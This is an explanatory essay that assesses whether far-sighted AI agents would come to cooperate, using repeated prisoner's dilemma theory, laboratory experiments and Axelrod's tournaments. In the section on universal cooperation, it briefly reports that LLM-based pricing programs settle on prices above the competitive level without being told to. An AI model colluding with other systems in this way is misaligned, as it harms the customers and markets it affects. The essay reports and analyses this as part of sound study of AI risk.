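# Would far-sighted artificial agents converge on cooperation by simulating repeated interactions?

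## What is the argument that far-sighted agents would come to cooperate?

Some writers on artificial intelligence (AI) argue that a sufficiently far-sighted artificial agent, meaning a program that acts in pursuit of goals, would choose to cooperate with others, because over a long run of dealings cooperation pays better than conflict. The argument draws on game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, and on computer models of evolution. It bears on the debate over AI risk because, if foresight by itself leads to cooperation, more capable systems should also be safer ones. In steps, it runs as follows:

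1. Agents meet the same other agents again and again.
2. They give the far future nearly as much weight as the present.
3. They can simulate how different ways of behaving fare over many generations of such meetings.
4. In those simulations cooperators prosper, and agents that destroy one another do not.
5. Therefore the agents choose cooperation.

### Versions of the argument

Few authors state all five steps. In an early version of the argument, *Ethics for Machines*, the nanotechnology researcher J. Storrs Hall (2000) described moral codes as rules that evolved because societies tended to prosper when their members followed them, even against their own interest. In a later talk with the same title, Hall argued that an AI that looks far enough ahead will be honest, because intelligent neighbours will probably discover a cheat. Hall compared cheating to a mistake made by early chess programs,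 which searched only a few moves ahead and so would take a pawn with the queen and lose the queen on the next move.

François Chaubard makes a bolder claim in *Perhaps the Golden Rule is a Nash Equilibrium assuming Sufficient Intelligence*, a reply to a talk by Joe Carlsmith, who has put the chance of an existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI by 2070 at more than 10%. Chaubard's "strong claim" is that among sufficiently intelligent agents the best policy is to treat others as you would like them to treat you, and that AI will discover this policy as humans did. The evidence is mostly about animals and history. Empathy appears alongside intelligence in humans, dolphins, elephants and some primates, and on Chaubard's reading humanity has grown less barbaric as it has grown more intelligent. The dangerous AI would then be one that isn't intelligent enough to find the rule, though Chaubard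 adds that the AI must also be self-aware. Chaubard allows that Carlsmith could be right.

A more recent forum essay, *Attractor Basins, Pattern-Agency, and the Case for ASI Benevolence*, argues that a mind able to model every consequence of its actions across vast stretches of time would see that defection wrecks the systems it depends on, and would find cooperation the only rational choice. The essay limits this prediction to superintelligent systems descended from today's language models, and says that experiments in which more intelligent systems defect more would count against it.

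*Cooperative Evolutionary Pressure and Diminishing Returns Might Explain the Fermi Paradox* (Vallstrom, 2024) gives an evolutionary argument for cooperation that does not require foresight. Vallstrom imagines two pairs of equally able foragers, one pair who share and one pair who hoard. In each pair, one forager happens to bring home a large haul, most of it worth little to someone already fed, and the other finds nothing. The lucky sharer feeds the unlucky one, who returns the favour when their luck reverses, and both live. The lucky hoarder lets the other hoarder starve, then starves too the next time food is scarce. Vallstrom concludes that AIs which meet the conditions for evolution will come under the same pressure to cooperate as living things. But the result depends heavily on sharers being paired with each other, since a sharer paired with a hoarder would feed the hoarder in the good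 season and die in the bad one.

The broader idea that intelligence brings good behaviour is familiar enough for psychologists to study it. *Is an Intelligent Machine a Moral Machine?* reports nine studies, with 3,895 participants in all, on whether people infer a machine's morality from its intelligence. Fox and Shulman (2010) gave an early rebuttal of the idea in *Superintelligence does not imply benevolence*. They considered three ways in which intelligence might improve conduct: good conduct might serve the agent's other goals, the agent might have a lasting benevolent disposition, or it might value human welfare for its own sake. They judged each insufficient, or unlikely to arise in a highly intelligent AI without deliberate design. The argument from foresight relies on good conduct serving the agent's other goals, so it gives the agent a reason to cooperate only while cooperation serves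 those goals. Chaubard's further step, from agents who see that cooperation benefits them to agents who adopt human values, needs separate support.

### The prisoner's dilemma and the repeated game

Game theorists usually study cooperation through the prisoner's dilemma. Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher discussed puzzles of this form at the RAND Corporation in 1950, and Albert Tucker supplied the name and the story of two prisoners, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma*. Hofstadter (1983), in *The Prisoner's Dilemma, Computer Tournaments and the Evolution of Cooperation*, tells it as a secret trade. Two people each leave a bag in the forest for the other to collect. Either can cooperate by leaving a full bag, or defect by leaving an empty one. One player's payoffs are:

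| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Player cooperates** | R = 3 | S = 0 |
| **Player defects** | T = 5 | P = 1 |

The letters stand for the temptation to defect (T), the reward for mutual cooperation (R), the punishment for mutual defection (P) and the sucker's payoff (S). If the other player cooperates, defecting earns 5 instead of 3. If the other defects, defecting earns 1 instead of 0. Each player therefore does better by defecting whatever the other does, but if both defect, they get 1 each when they could have had 3. Any payoffs in the order T > R > P > S create the same dilemma. Theorists usually add the condition 2R > T + S, which holds here because 6 > 5, so that players cannot beat steady cooperation by taking turns to exploit each other. In a simpler version, the donation form, a cooperator gives up c to provide the other player with a larger benefit b, so T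 = b, R = b − c, P = 0 and S = −c.

An equilibrium, or Nash equilibrium, is a set of strategies in which no player can gain by changing only their own. When the players meet only once, mutual defection is the only equilibrium. Repetition changes this because the same players face the same choice many times and can react to what happened before. A strategy in a repeated game is therefore a rule for responding to the past. Five such rules come up often in the literature. The last column shows each rule's opening moves against a partner that always defects, with C for cooperate and D for defect.

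| Strategy | Rule | First four moves against Always Defect |
|---|---|---|
| Always Cooperate | Cooperate whatever happens | C C C C |
| Always Defect | Defect whatever happens | D D D D |
| Tit-for-Tat | Cooperate first, then copy the other player's last move | C D D D |
| Grim Trigger | Cooperate until the other player defects once, then defect for ever | C D D D |
| Win-Stay, Lose-Shift | Cooperate first; afterwards cooperate if both made the same move last time, and defect if they differed | C D C D |

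No strategy is best against all the others, as Hofstadter shows with two opponents. The best reply to Always Defect is to defect every time. Against Grim Trigger, which Hofstadter calls Massive Retaliatory Strike, a player who defects gets a payoff of 5 once and at most 1 in every later round, so in a long enough game it is better to keep cooperating.

The table also helps assess Chaubard's claim about the golden rule. If the rule means treating others well whatever they do, it amounts to Always Cooperate, and two players who follow it are not in equilibrium, since either could get 5 a round instead of 3 by defecting. If it means treating others well as long as they reciprocate, it resembles Tit-for-Tat or Grim Trigger, and two sufficiently patient players of either strategy are in equilibrium. But this second version includes a threat to stop cooperating, which the golden rule as people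 ordinarily understand it does not.

How much that threat matters depends on the discount factor δ, a number between 0 and 1 that gives the weight of the next round relative to the present one. A payoff of 3 counts as 3δ if it comes one round later and 3δ² if two rounds later, so endless mutual cooperation is worth 3 + 3δ + 3δ² + …, or 3/(1 − δ). If δ is 0.9, the total is 30, and a payoff of 3 ten rounds away still counts for about 1. If δ is 0.5, the total is 6, and the same distant payoff counts for about 0.003.

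Axelrod (1984), in *The Evolution of Cooperation*, gives two reasons why later payoffs count for less. Players tend to value a payoff less the longer they must wait for it, and there is always some chance that they will not meet again. Laboratory experiments mostly use the second. In the standard design that Frechette and Yuksel (2016) describe, the game continues after every round with a fixed probability δ that the players know. In the basic theory, the two reasons have the same effect. When both apply, the discount factor is the value a player places on the next round's payoff, relative to the same payoff now, multiplied by the probability that the next round happens. An agent that values the next round's payoff at 99% of the same payoff now, but has a 50% chance of meeting the other player again, has a discount factor just under 0.5.

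The two reasons have very different implications for the argument about AI, because a designer might build an agent with hardly any time preference, but the chance of another round depends on the situation. Hofstadter imagines a trader who, after years of honest exchange, secretly learns that the other trader will die within a month or two. A self-interested trader then has a strong reason to leave an empty bag, and looking further ahead only makes that reason clearer. In *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative*, Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues (2026) doubt that AI systems will often be in situations that favour cooperation. They argue that selection produces cooperation where partners meet repeatedly and can identify one another, where reputation and punishment work, and where selection has time to act before the damage piles up. AI systems often deal anonymously or through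 intermediaries, and their owners can retrain them or deploy them through shells that hide who is accountable.

The simulations in the argument are usually evolutionary, meaning that strategies play one another in a computer model and the higher-scoring ones become more common in the next generation. Researchers use them to test whether a rare strategy can invade (spread through a population that uses another strategy) and how well strategies perform when there is noise (a chance that a player makes a move by mistake or misreads another player's move).

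### Patience, prediction and simulation

Foresight covers several abilities that an agent can have separately. One is patience, which means giving future payoffs a high weight, as an agent with a discount factor near 1 does. Another is prediction, which means forecasting how others will respond to one's own actions. A swindler may predict his victims' reactions perfectly but care little about future payoffs, while someone who saves for decades may never consider how anyone else will react.

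Hall does not separate foresight from patience. The chess program that loses its queen has searched too few moves ahead, and a deeper search fixes this by improving its predictions. Patience hardly matters here, since a win on move 60 counts as much as a win on move 30. But an agent that cares little about later rounds will still care little about them however well it predicts them. More intelligence may well improve an agent's predictions, but it does not obviously make the agent more patient, because patience is part of what the agent wants. The argument that a mind able to see every consequence must cooperate therefore also has to assume that the mind cares about what happens later.

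Researchers can study prediction in isolation. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2025), in *Evolving General Cooperation with a Bayesian Theory of Mind*, built a strategy that models the minds of other players and entered it in an evolutionary competition. It beat existing fixed rules and sustained cooperation across a wider range of environments and noise levels than earlier approaches. Prediction is harder outside such models, and Trivedi and colleagues give three reasons. A powerful new system creates situations with no precedent to learn from. People and programs change their behaviour when they expect a forecast. And the possible combinations of everyone's responses soon become too numerous to compute.

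A far-sighted agent could also simulate whole populations of strategies playing one another over many generations and see which ones spread. The agent must decide which strategies to include, the payoff of each outcome, how often players meet again and how much noise there is, and any of these choices can change which strategy wins. Even if the simulation is correct, the agent still has to work out what a result about a population means for its own next move against a particular opponent. Simulating strategies in this way is also different from the claim that an AI would behave well because it might itself be inside a simulation, a possibility that *Foundations of Cooperative AI* (Conitzer and Oesterheld, 2023) treats as a separate problem.

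### Stable, usual or universal cooperation

Defenders of the argument draw conclusions of very different strength, and evidence for a weak one often does duty for a strong one.

The most modest conclusion is that cooperation can be stable among sufficiently patient players. This is true, because if both use Grim Trigger, neither gains by defecting. But mutual defection is also stable, however patient the players are, because a player who cooperates against Always Defect gets 0 instead of 1 in that round and never makes up the loss. Both outcomes are equilibria of the same repeated game. Conitzer and Oesterheld point to the folk theorem, a family of results showing that patient players can sustain a vast range of outcomes in equilibrium. The folk theorem does not settle which equilibrium the players will reach, which is the problem of equilibrium selection. Each player may aim for the equilibrium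 that suits it slightly better, and the resulting combination of strategies may be neither an equilibrium nor good for anyone.

Cooperation can be an equilibrium without being the usual outcome, as experiments with people show. *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games* (Dal Bó and Fréchette, 2016) pooled 157,170 choices by 2,415 people and found that even when cooperation can be an equilibrium, there is no guarantee that most players will cooperate. Cooperation rates were high only where cooperating was a good bet despite uncertainty about what the other player would do. In a 1978 experiment by Roth and Murnighan, people cooperated in only about 36% of first rounds, even though the chance of another round was roughly nine in ten.

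Experience greatly affects how often people cooperate. From later experiments, Dal Bó and Fréchette estimate that with the same payoffs and the same chance of another round, about 62% of players would cooperate at the start of their first repeated game and about 81% at the start of their fifteenth. This somewhat supports the argument, since an agent that could simulate many games might cooperate as often as experienced players from the start. But when the chance of another round is only about one in ten, the estimates fall with experience, from 49% to 20%. With practice, people seem to learn what their situation rewards, which is sometimes defection.

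The strongest version of the conclusion is that every far-sighted agent cooperates with everyone. Chaubard's reassurance depends on something close to this, because humans are safe only if AI systems cooperate with them as well as with one another. Repeated games give little support for it. An agent has reason to cooperate with those who can reward or punish it later, and two agents can cooperate at the expense of somebody else. Trivedi and colleagues cite pricing programs built on language models that cooperate in this way. In markets with few sellers, the programs settle on prices above the competitive level without being told to, so customers pay more.

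## How patient must an agent be before cooperation pays?

With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, two Grim Trigger players have no reason to defect on each other if their discount factor is at least 0.5. For an agent with no time preference, a discount factor of 0.5 means a 50% chance of another round after each one, or an average of two rounds in total. This requires far less foresight than planning over many generations. The harder questions are what the players know about when the game will end and what they expect of each other.

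### Thresholds for three strategies

Suppose the partner plays Grim Trigger. Cooperating in every round earns R each time, which is worth R/(1 − δ) in total. Defecting now earns T once. The partner then defects for ever, and the best reply is to defect as well, for P a round. Cooperation does at least as well when

R/(1 − δ) ≥ T + δP/(1 − δ), which rearranges to δ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P).

Suppose a player earns 5 for defecting against a cooperator, 3 for mutual cooperation, 1 for mutual defection and 0 for cooperating against a defector. If each player responds to a defection by defecting permanently, cooperation pays when the discount factor δ is at least 2/4, or 0.5. At δ = 0.6, steady cooperation is worth 7.5 and defection is worth 6.5. At δ = 0.4, cooperation is worth 5 and defection is worth about 5.7. No punishment in this game is harsher than permanent defection, so no other strategy can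 sustain steady mutual cooperation at a δ below 0.5.

Tit-for-Tat forgives, which gives a defector a second way to profit. A player can defect, cooperate once to win the partner back, and defect again, earning 5, 0, 5, 0 and so on. That sequence is worth (T + δS)/(1 − δ²), and steady cooperation matches it only when δ ≥ (T − R)/(R − S), which is 2/3. At δ = 0.6 the alternating player gets 7.8 against 7.5 for a steady cooperator. (With some other payoffs, permanent defection is the more tempting choice, and the Grim Trigger threshold applies.)

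Win-Stay, Lose-Shift is even easier to exploit, because it returns to cooperation after every round of mutual defection. A permanent defector earns 5 and 1 in alternating rounds against it. This averages 3, the same as steady cooperation, but the 5 comes first, so the defector comes out slightly ahead at any δ below 1. In the donation form, the strategy can sustain cooperation if b is more than twice c.

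| Partner's strategy | Most tempting alternative to cooperation | δ needed | With 5, 3, 1, 0 | Donation form |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grim Trigger | Defect in every round | (T − R)/(T − P) | 1/2 | c/b |
| Tit-for-Tat | Defect and cooperate by turns | (T − R)/(R − S) | 2/3 | c/b |
| Win-Stay, Lose-Shift | Defect in every round | (T − R)/(R − P) | 1, so never enough | c/(b − c) |

An equilibrium can also rest on a threat that a player would rather not carry out. An equilibrium is subgame perfect if following the strategies remains in each player's interest after any history, including one that contains a defection. Grim Trigger meets this standard once δ reaches 0.5, since defecting is the best reply to a partner who will defect forever. Tit-for-Tat generally does not, because a player can do better by forgiving a defection than by punishing it. If one of two Tit-for-Tat players defects by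 mistake when δ is 0.9 and the other retaliates, they then take turns defecting, which is worth about 26 to the retaliator. Overlooking the mistake would be worth 30.

### A known last round

These thresholds assume that there is always some chance of another round. Suppose instead that two players know they will meet exactly 100 times. In round 100, no later round can reward cooperation, so both defect. In round 99, both know they will defect in round 100 whatever happens now, so cooperating again earns no later reward and both defect. The same reasoning, called backward induction, applies to every earlier round, so each player earns 100 in total when each could have earned 300 if both had cooperated. Players also defect in every round of a million-round game, even if they are perfectly patient (δ = 1).

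Foresight works against cooperation when agents can tell which round is the last. García and van Veelen (2018) point out in *No Strategy Can Win in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* that a program with too few internal states to count the rounds may not be able to tell, and cooperation can then be an equilibrium. This no longer applies to a program with enough memory to keep count.

If every round leads to another with probability δ, the players have no known last round to reason backwards from, and they face the same choice each time. If they know a latest possible end date, however, they can reason backwards from that, even if the actual date is uncertain. Some critics object that laboratory games always have such a date, since nobody expects an experiment to run into next year. Dal Bó and Fréchette answer that the players would have to give exactly zero probability to another round at some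 point, and that players who had actually reached that point would have little reason to do so.

Uncertainty about the other player can also sustain cooperation in a game of fixed length. Suppose each player thinks there is a small chance that the other is a committed Grim Trigger player, who will never defect first. A selfish player then gains by behaving like one for most of the game, since an early defection would reveal its selfishness and end the cooperation. Fudenberg and Maskin (1986) showed in *The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information* that changing which unusual strategy the players suspect can produce nearly every outcome possible in an endless game, however small the probability of that strategy.

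People respond to a known end, though less completely than backward induction implies. Dal Bó and Fréchette found that people often cooperate in the early rounds of fixed-length games, but cooperation falls close to zero in the last round. They found no such drop in games with a random ending. In *Cooperation under the Shadow of the Future*, Dal Bó compared both kinds of game and found significantly more cooperation when the end was random. However, a later experiment found that people contributed no more to a shared fund under a random ending. Reuben and Suetens let players choose one move in case the round was the last and another in case it was not. Players defected more often in the last-round case, so much of their cooperation was meant to influence their partner's future behaviour.

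### What the folk theorem allows

Fudenberg and Maskin's main theorem is that, in repeated games without a fixed end, sufficiently patient players can sustain in equilibrium any feasible combination of average payoffs that gives everyone more than their reservation value. The reservation value is the lowest payoff the others can force on a player who responds as well as possible.

In symbols, let uᵢ(a) be player i's payoff in one round when the players choose the actions a. The reservation value mᵢ is the minimum, over the other players' strategies, of the most that i can get in reply. Let V be the set of average payoffs that the players can reach by combining outcomes, with the help of a shared random signal if necessary. Then for every v in V with vᵢ > mᵢ for all i, there is some δ* < 1 such that, for every δ between δ* and 1, the repeated game has an equilibrium in which

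(1 − δ)[uᵢ(a¹) + δuᵢ(a²) + δ²uᵢ(a³) + …] = vᵢ for every player i,

where aᵗ stands for the actions in round t. The factor 1 − δ turns a discounted total into an average per round.

Older versions of the theorem allowed threats that nobody would want to carry out. Fudenberg and Maskin proved it with discounting for subgame perfect equilibria, which rule out such threats. Their result always holds for two players, but with three or more it needs an extra condition that makes it possible to reward the players who carry out a punishment. In their two-player proof, after any deviation, both players hold each other to the lowest payoff for a set number of rounds, then return to the original plan.

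In the prisoner's dilemma the reservation value is P, because the worst a partner can do is defect. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, patient players can therefore settle on any feasible pair of average payoffs that gives each player more than 1. The table gives four patterns that can be equilibria. In each, both players defect forever as soon as either departs from it.

| Pattern | Average payoffs | δ needed |
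|---|---|---|
| Both always defect | 1 and 1 | any |
| The players take turns to defect on each other | 2.5 and 2.5 | 0.25 |
| Both always cooperate | 3 and 3 | 0.5 |
| One defects every third round, the other always cooperates | 3.7 and 2 | about 0.74 |

As δ rises, more patterns join the list and none leaves it. Mutual defection is on it at every level of patience, and the most unequal arrangement here needs the most patience. In the last row, the exploited player can break the arrangement in the round just before the partner is due to defect. At δ = 0.6, sticking to it is worth about 5.2 and breaking it 6.5, so the player breaks it. At δ = 0.9, sticking to it is worth 20 and breaking it only 14. A patient player accepts the unequal arrangement because permanent defection would be worse. In principle, one side can get up to about 4.3 a round while the other cooperates every time and gets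 barely more than 1.

*Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (2022) gives a similar example, in which one player cooperates 70% of the time and the other always does. With the payoffs used here, the first would average 3.6 and the second 2.1. According to the paper, strategies taken from different equilibria typically fail to cooperate with each other. Suppose a player who expects to defect every third round meets a Grim Trigger player. Both cooperate for two rounds, then the first player defects in round 3, the Grim Trigger player retaliates in round 4, and both defect from round 5 on.

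### Doubt about the partner

Supporters of the argument from foresight can reasonably reply that a real agent does not know which strategy its partner has chosen, so it must weigh the risk of being exploited against the chance of a long and profitable relationship. Patience shifts that balance heavily towards cooperation.

Suppose the partner plays Tit-for-Tat with probability p and Always Defect otherwise, and the agent has to choose between the same two strategies. If the partner always defects, playing Tit-for-Tat costs the agent 1 point, because it gets 0 instead of 1 in the first round and defects from then on. If the partner reciprocates, Tit-for-Tat earns 3/(1 − δ), while Always Defect earns 5 + δ/(1 − δ). At δ = 0.9 these come to 30 and 14. The agent thus risks 1 point to gain 16, which is worth doing if p is at least 1/17. At δ = 0.6 it risks 1 point to gain 1, so p must be at least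 1/2. In general, cooperation pays when

p ≥ (1 − δ)/(3δ − 1).

| δ | Loss if the partner always defects | Gain if the partner reciprocates | Probability needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.6 | 1 | 1 | 1/2 |
| 0.75 | 1 | 4 | 1/5 |
| 0.9 | 1 | 16 | 1/17 |
| 0.99 | 1 | 196 | 1/197 |

As δ approaches 1, the numerator of the formula approaches zero and the denominator approaches 2, so the probability needed approaches zero. A very patient agent should therefore try cooperation even with a partner who will almost certainly defect. Game theorists call cooperation risk dominant when the probability needed is 1/2 or less, so that cooperating is the better choice for an agent who thinks its partner is equally likely to play either strategy. With these payoffs, cooperation becomes risk dominant at δ = 0.6.

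This is a reason to expect patient agents to cooperate more, which the folk theorem alone does not provide. But it depends on considering only two strategies. At δ = 0.6, for instance, an agent facing Tit-for-Tat would do even better by alternating between defecting and cooperating. A partner might also use Suspicious Tit-for-Tat, which defects first and then copies the other player's last move. Two players using it defect forever, however patient they are. In the experiments that Dal Bó and Fréchette reviewed, up to 14% of players appeared to follow this strategy.

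The calculation also depends on how much a cooperator can lose. If the sucker's payoff, S, falls from 0 to −15, the threshold for Grim Trigger stays at 0.5 because it doesn't depend on S. But at δ = 0.75 the probability needed rises from 1/5 to 4/5, because the first round now puts 16 points at risk for a gain of 4. Greater patience would still lower this probability, provided that the loss is finite and the agent survives to play again. But if a partner could end the game by attacking, patience can also make an attack more attractive.

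### Repeated games with people

Experiments with people can test how far behaviour follows these calculations. Dal Bó and Fréchette's survey draws on 15 papers and 32 combinations of payoffs and δ. People could learn because they played at least seven repeated games under the same conditions, usually with a new partner each time. The table gives the share who cooperated in the first round of a game.

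| Conditions | First game | Seventh game | Fifteenth game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steady cooperation cannot be an equilibrium | 34% | 14% | 17% |
| Steady cooperation can be an equilibrium | 51% | 49% | 53% |
| Cooperation is not risk dominant | 36% | 16% | 20% |
| Cooperation is risk dominant | 54% | 56% | 63% |

Players below the equilibrium threshold learned to defect, as the theory predicts. Above it, about half cooperated, and the average changed little with practice. Where cooperation could be an equilibrium but was not risk dominant, Dal Bó and Fréchette found cooperation rates close to those in games played only once. The probability needed therefore predicts behaviour better than the threshold alone. One group of 20 people played a game equivalent to the example with a sucker's payoff of −15, at δ = 0.75, and very few cooperated.

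The same data are also evidence that patience alone does not ensure cooperation. In the survey's most patient condition, δ was 0.95 and the payoffs were 50, 32, 25 and 12. By the calculation above, cooperating was worthwhile for a player who thought the partner had at least a one-in-ten chance of reciprocating. Yet only 60% of the 36 players opened the seventh game with cooperation. When players of this game wrote down their strategies in full, 53% chose Always Defect at δ = 0.5, 47% at 0.75, 14% at 0.9 and 22% at 0.95.

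Newer results are more favourable to cooperation. In *Algorithmic Cooperation*, Kasberger, Martin and colleagues (2026) tested 240 people at δ = 0.9 and 0.95, with larger rewards for mutual cooperation than in the survey's most patient condition. They combined their results with earlier data and report that cooperation generally rose with both δ and the reward, reaching 90%. The only exception was at the highest reward, where people cooperated less at δ = 0.95 than at 0.9.

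Chance also affected players' choices. Dal Bó and Fréchette estimate that a player was 12 percentage points more likely to open with cooperation if the previous partner had done so. A previous game of 15 rounds instead of 5 added about 6 points, although game lengths were random and one game's length didn't predict the next. Groups that start near the dividing line could therefore reach different levels of cooperation by luck.

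Players' own patience seems to have little effect on whether they cooperate. One study in the survey found no link between the two. This is not very surprising, because a laboratory session lasts an hour or two and the experimenter sets δ through the chance of another round.

### Does intelligence help?

The survey, finished in 2016, found no robust evidence that more intelligent people cooperate more in repeated games. In a larger experiment with 792 people, Proto, Rustichini and Sofianos (2016, *Intelligence, Personality and Gains from Cooperation in Repeated Interactions*) have since found a strong effect, though only under some conditions. Participants played a series of games. In the main comparison, they took a test of abstract reasoning and two days later played the prisoner's dilemma for 45 minutes. The experimenters put high scorers and low scorers in separate sessions without telling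 them why. The payoffs were 50, 48, 25 and 12, and the chance of another round was 0.75.

Both groups started with similar rates of cooperation. Over the session, the high scorers' rate rose to between 80% and 90%, while the low scorers' stayed at about 40%. In the last five games, fewer than 5% of the high scorers were playing Always Defect, compared with 44% of the low scorers. The low scorers would have earned 28% more against the same partners with a strategy such as Tit-for-Tat. High scorers decided faster and so played more games, but a gap remained when Proto and colleagues compared players with equal experience.

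They attribute much of the difference to lapses. After a round in which both players had cooperated, low scorers were more likely to defect, which gained them 2 extra points immediately but damaged a profitable relationship. In a game with no conflict between present and future gains, the two groups cooperated equally well. This suggests that intelligence helps people carry out a long-run plan, which gives the argument from foresight some support.

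But more intelligent players did not cooperate in every setting. Proto and colleagues repeated the experiment with a 0.5 chance of another round. Mutual cooperation was more profitable than mutual defection, and with these payoffs Grim Trigger could sustain it at a δ of only 0.08. Cooperation was also risk dominant, since it was the better choice if a partner reciprocated with a probability above about 0.38. Yet cooperation was mostly low in both groups. It rose in just one of the high scorers' sessions and stayed level or fell in the others.

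Low scorers cooperated more when some of their partners were high scorers, but showing players each other's scores reduced cooperation. Lambrecht, Proto and colleagues (2023), in *Intelligence Disclosure and Cooperation in Repeated Interactions*, ran the prisoner's dilemma with 100 people, the same payoffs and a 0.75 chance of another round. In some sessions, each player saw their own test score and roughly what their partner had scored. This lowered cooperation in opening rounds by about 12 percentage points. The higher scorer in a pair clearly became less cooperative, while the evidence for the lower scorer was mixed. The drop was largest where the two scores were furthest apart, and Lambrecht and colleagues conclude that the more intelligent players trusted weaker partners less.

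## Which strategies win when they compete over many generations?

In computer competitions, strategies that start by cooperating and retaliate against defection usually outscore ruthless ones. This supports the claim, made in the argument from foresight, that cooperators prosper in simulations. But in long simulations where new strategies keep appearing, cooperation repeatedly collapses and recovers. How much of the time a population cooperates depends on factors such as the mutation rate, group size and how much individuals give up by cooperating.

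### Axelrod's tournaments

In 1979 the political scientist Robert Axelrod invited game theorists to submit computer programs for a tournament of the repeated prisoner's dilemma. He received fourteen and added one that moved at random. As Hofstadter describes it, each program played 200 rounds with every other program and with a copy of itself, and Axelrod ran the tournament five times to average out luck. The payoffs were 5, 3, 1 and 0 points. The psychologist Anatol Rapoport won with Tit-for-Tat, the shortest entry, which scored the most points overall.

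Tit-for-Tat never scores more than its partner in a match, because it never defects first. It won the tournament because both sides scored well in most of its matches. A cleverer entry called Joss did worse. It played Tit-for-Tat, except that it defected 10% of the time after its partner had cooperated. When it did this to Tit-for-Tat, the two programs began to take turns defecting. From Joss's next unprovoked defection onward, both defected in every round. Axelrod concluded that the entrants had not looked far enough ahead. They had considered the gain from a defection and the partner's retaliation, but not how their own program would respond to the retaliation, so in this case more foresight would have led to more cooperation.

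Axelrod sent this analysis to everyone who entered a second tournament, which drew 62 programs from six countries. This time the players did not know when a match would end. Tit-for-Tat won again, although Rapoport was the only person to submit it. Fourteen of the top fifteen programs never defected first, compared with only one of the bottom fifteen. But the results depended on who else had entered. Tit-for-Two-Tats, which retaliates only after two defections in a row, would have won the first tournament but came 24th in the second, because some entrants had written programs to take advantage of forgiving ones.

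In *Reviving, reproducing, and revisiting Axelrod's second tournament*, Knight, Campbell and colleagues (2025) restored the original code and ran the tournament 25,000 times. Tit-for-Tat won 63% of the reruns. A program by Otto Borufsen, which resembles Tit-for-Tat but has extra rules for ending mutual retaliation, won 31%. The field suited Tit-for-Tat, since the programs cooperated in 75% of their moves on average, and many entrants had designed theirs to work well with it. When Knight and colleagues added 209 later strategies, the best of the original entries came 16th. Most of the top places went to strategies trained by computer to play the game. These cooperated with one another but appeared to exploit weaker programs.

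### How exploiters rise and then starve

Axelrod also used the second tournament's results to simulate a population of programs over many generations. Each program began with an equal share, and the better it scored, the more copies it had in the next generation. No new programs could appear. Harrington, the only program in the top fifteen that would defect before its opponent did, grew for about 200 generations by exploiting weak programs, then declined as those programs died out. By generation 1,000, Harrington was extinct and Tit-for-Tat was the most common and fastest-growing program.

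Three strategies are enough to reproduce this pattern. In this example, every match lasts ten rounds, but the players do not know this. The table shows what each row's strategy earns in a match against each column's strategy.

| | Always Cooperate | Always Defect | Tit-for-Tat |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Always Cooperate** | 30 | 0 | 30 |
| **Always Defect** | 50 | 10 | 14 |
| **Tit-for-Tat** | 30 | 9 | 30 |

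In each generation, a strategy's new share is its old share multiplied by its average score and divided by the population's average score. If the three strategies start with equal shares, their shares change as follows.

| Generation | Always Cooperate | Always Defect | Tit-for-Tat |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| 4 | 20% | 41% | 39% |
| 10 | 13% | 21% | 66% |
| 15 | 14% | 3% | 83% |
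| 20 | 14% | under 1% | 86% |

Always Defect leads at first because it earns 50 from every unconditional cooperator. As those cooperators become rarer, more of its matches earn it only 14 from Tit-for-Tat or 10 from other Always Defect players, while Tit-for-Tat players earn 30 from one another.

Axelrod concluded that cooperation, once established, is permanent: "The gear wheels of social evolution have a ratchet." Reciprocators can spread among defectors from a small share of the population (1/17 with these payoffs and a discount factor of 0.9), but defectors cannot spread among reciprocators even if they arrive in groups. The last row of the table points to a weakness in this claim, because unconditional cooperators still make up 14% of the population and, with the defectors gone, score exactly as well as Tit-for-Tat.

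### Chance and fixation

In this calculation, a strategy's share follows exactly from its score, but in a real population of limited size, luck also matters. A Moran process includes this luck by replacing one player at a time. Suppose three of ten players use Tit-for-Tat and the other seven use Always Defect, with the same ten-round matches. One step of the process goes as follows.

1. **Play.** Everyone plays everyone else. A Tit-for-Tat player earns 30 from each of the two others and 9 from each of the seven defectors, or 123 in total. A defector earns 14 from each of the three Tit-for-Tat players and 10 from each of the six other defectors, or 102.
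2. **Reproduce.** The model picks one player to copy, with a probability proportional to its score. The Tit-for-Tat players have 369 of the population's 1,083 points, so the chance that the model copies one of them is 34%.
3. **Replace.** The copy takes the place of a player picked at random, who has a 30% chance of being a Tit-for-Tat player.

The number of Tit-for-Tat players therefore has a 24% chance of rising and a 20% chance of falling, and otherwise stays the same. Ten such steps make up a generation, in which the model replaces each player once on average. Some simulations, including García and van Veelen's, instead use a Wright–Fisher process, which replaces the whole population at once.

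Without mutation, one strategy eventually takes over the whole population, which is called fixation. In a population of N, a single newcomer that does exactly as well as everyone else has a 1/N probability of fixation, because each player is equally likely to become the ancestor of all later ones. Selection favours a newcomer whose probability is higher than that. In an example from *Comparing reactive and memory-one strategies of direct reciprocity*, a single Tit-for-Tat player among 99 defectors takes over with a probability of 0.013, compared with 0.01 for a neutral newcomer. Selection therefore favours Tit-for-Tat, but nearly 99% of such newcomers still die out, because a lone reciprocator scores slightly less than the defectors around it and needs luck to survive until there are others to cooperate with.

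### Mistakes and forgiveness

Tit-for-Tat also does poorly with noise, because a single mistake makes two Tit-for-Tat players take turns defecting. The table shows what happens with three strategies when the first player makes a mistake. Each cell gives the first player's move and then the second's.

| Both players use | Mistake | Next round | Round after | Round after that |
|---|---|---|---|---|
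| Tit-for-Tat | D C | C D | D C | C D |
| Win-Stay, Lose-Shift | D C | D D | C C | C C |
| Generous Tit-for-Tat, if the second player forgives at once | D C | C C | C C | C C |

Once two Tit-for-Tat players start taking turns defecting, only another mistake can stop them, and that mistake is as likely to lead to mutual defection as to mutual cooperation. If mistakes are rare, the pair spend half their time alternating, a quarter both cooperating and a quarter both defecting. They average 2.25 points a round, the same as two players who choose each move by tossing a coin.

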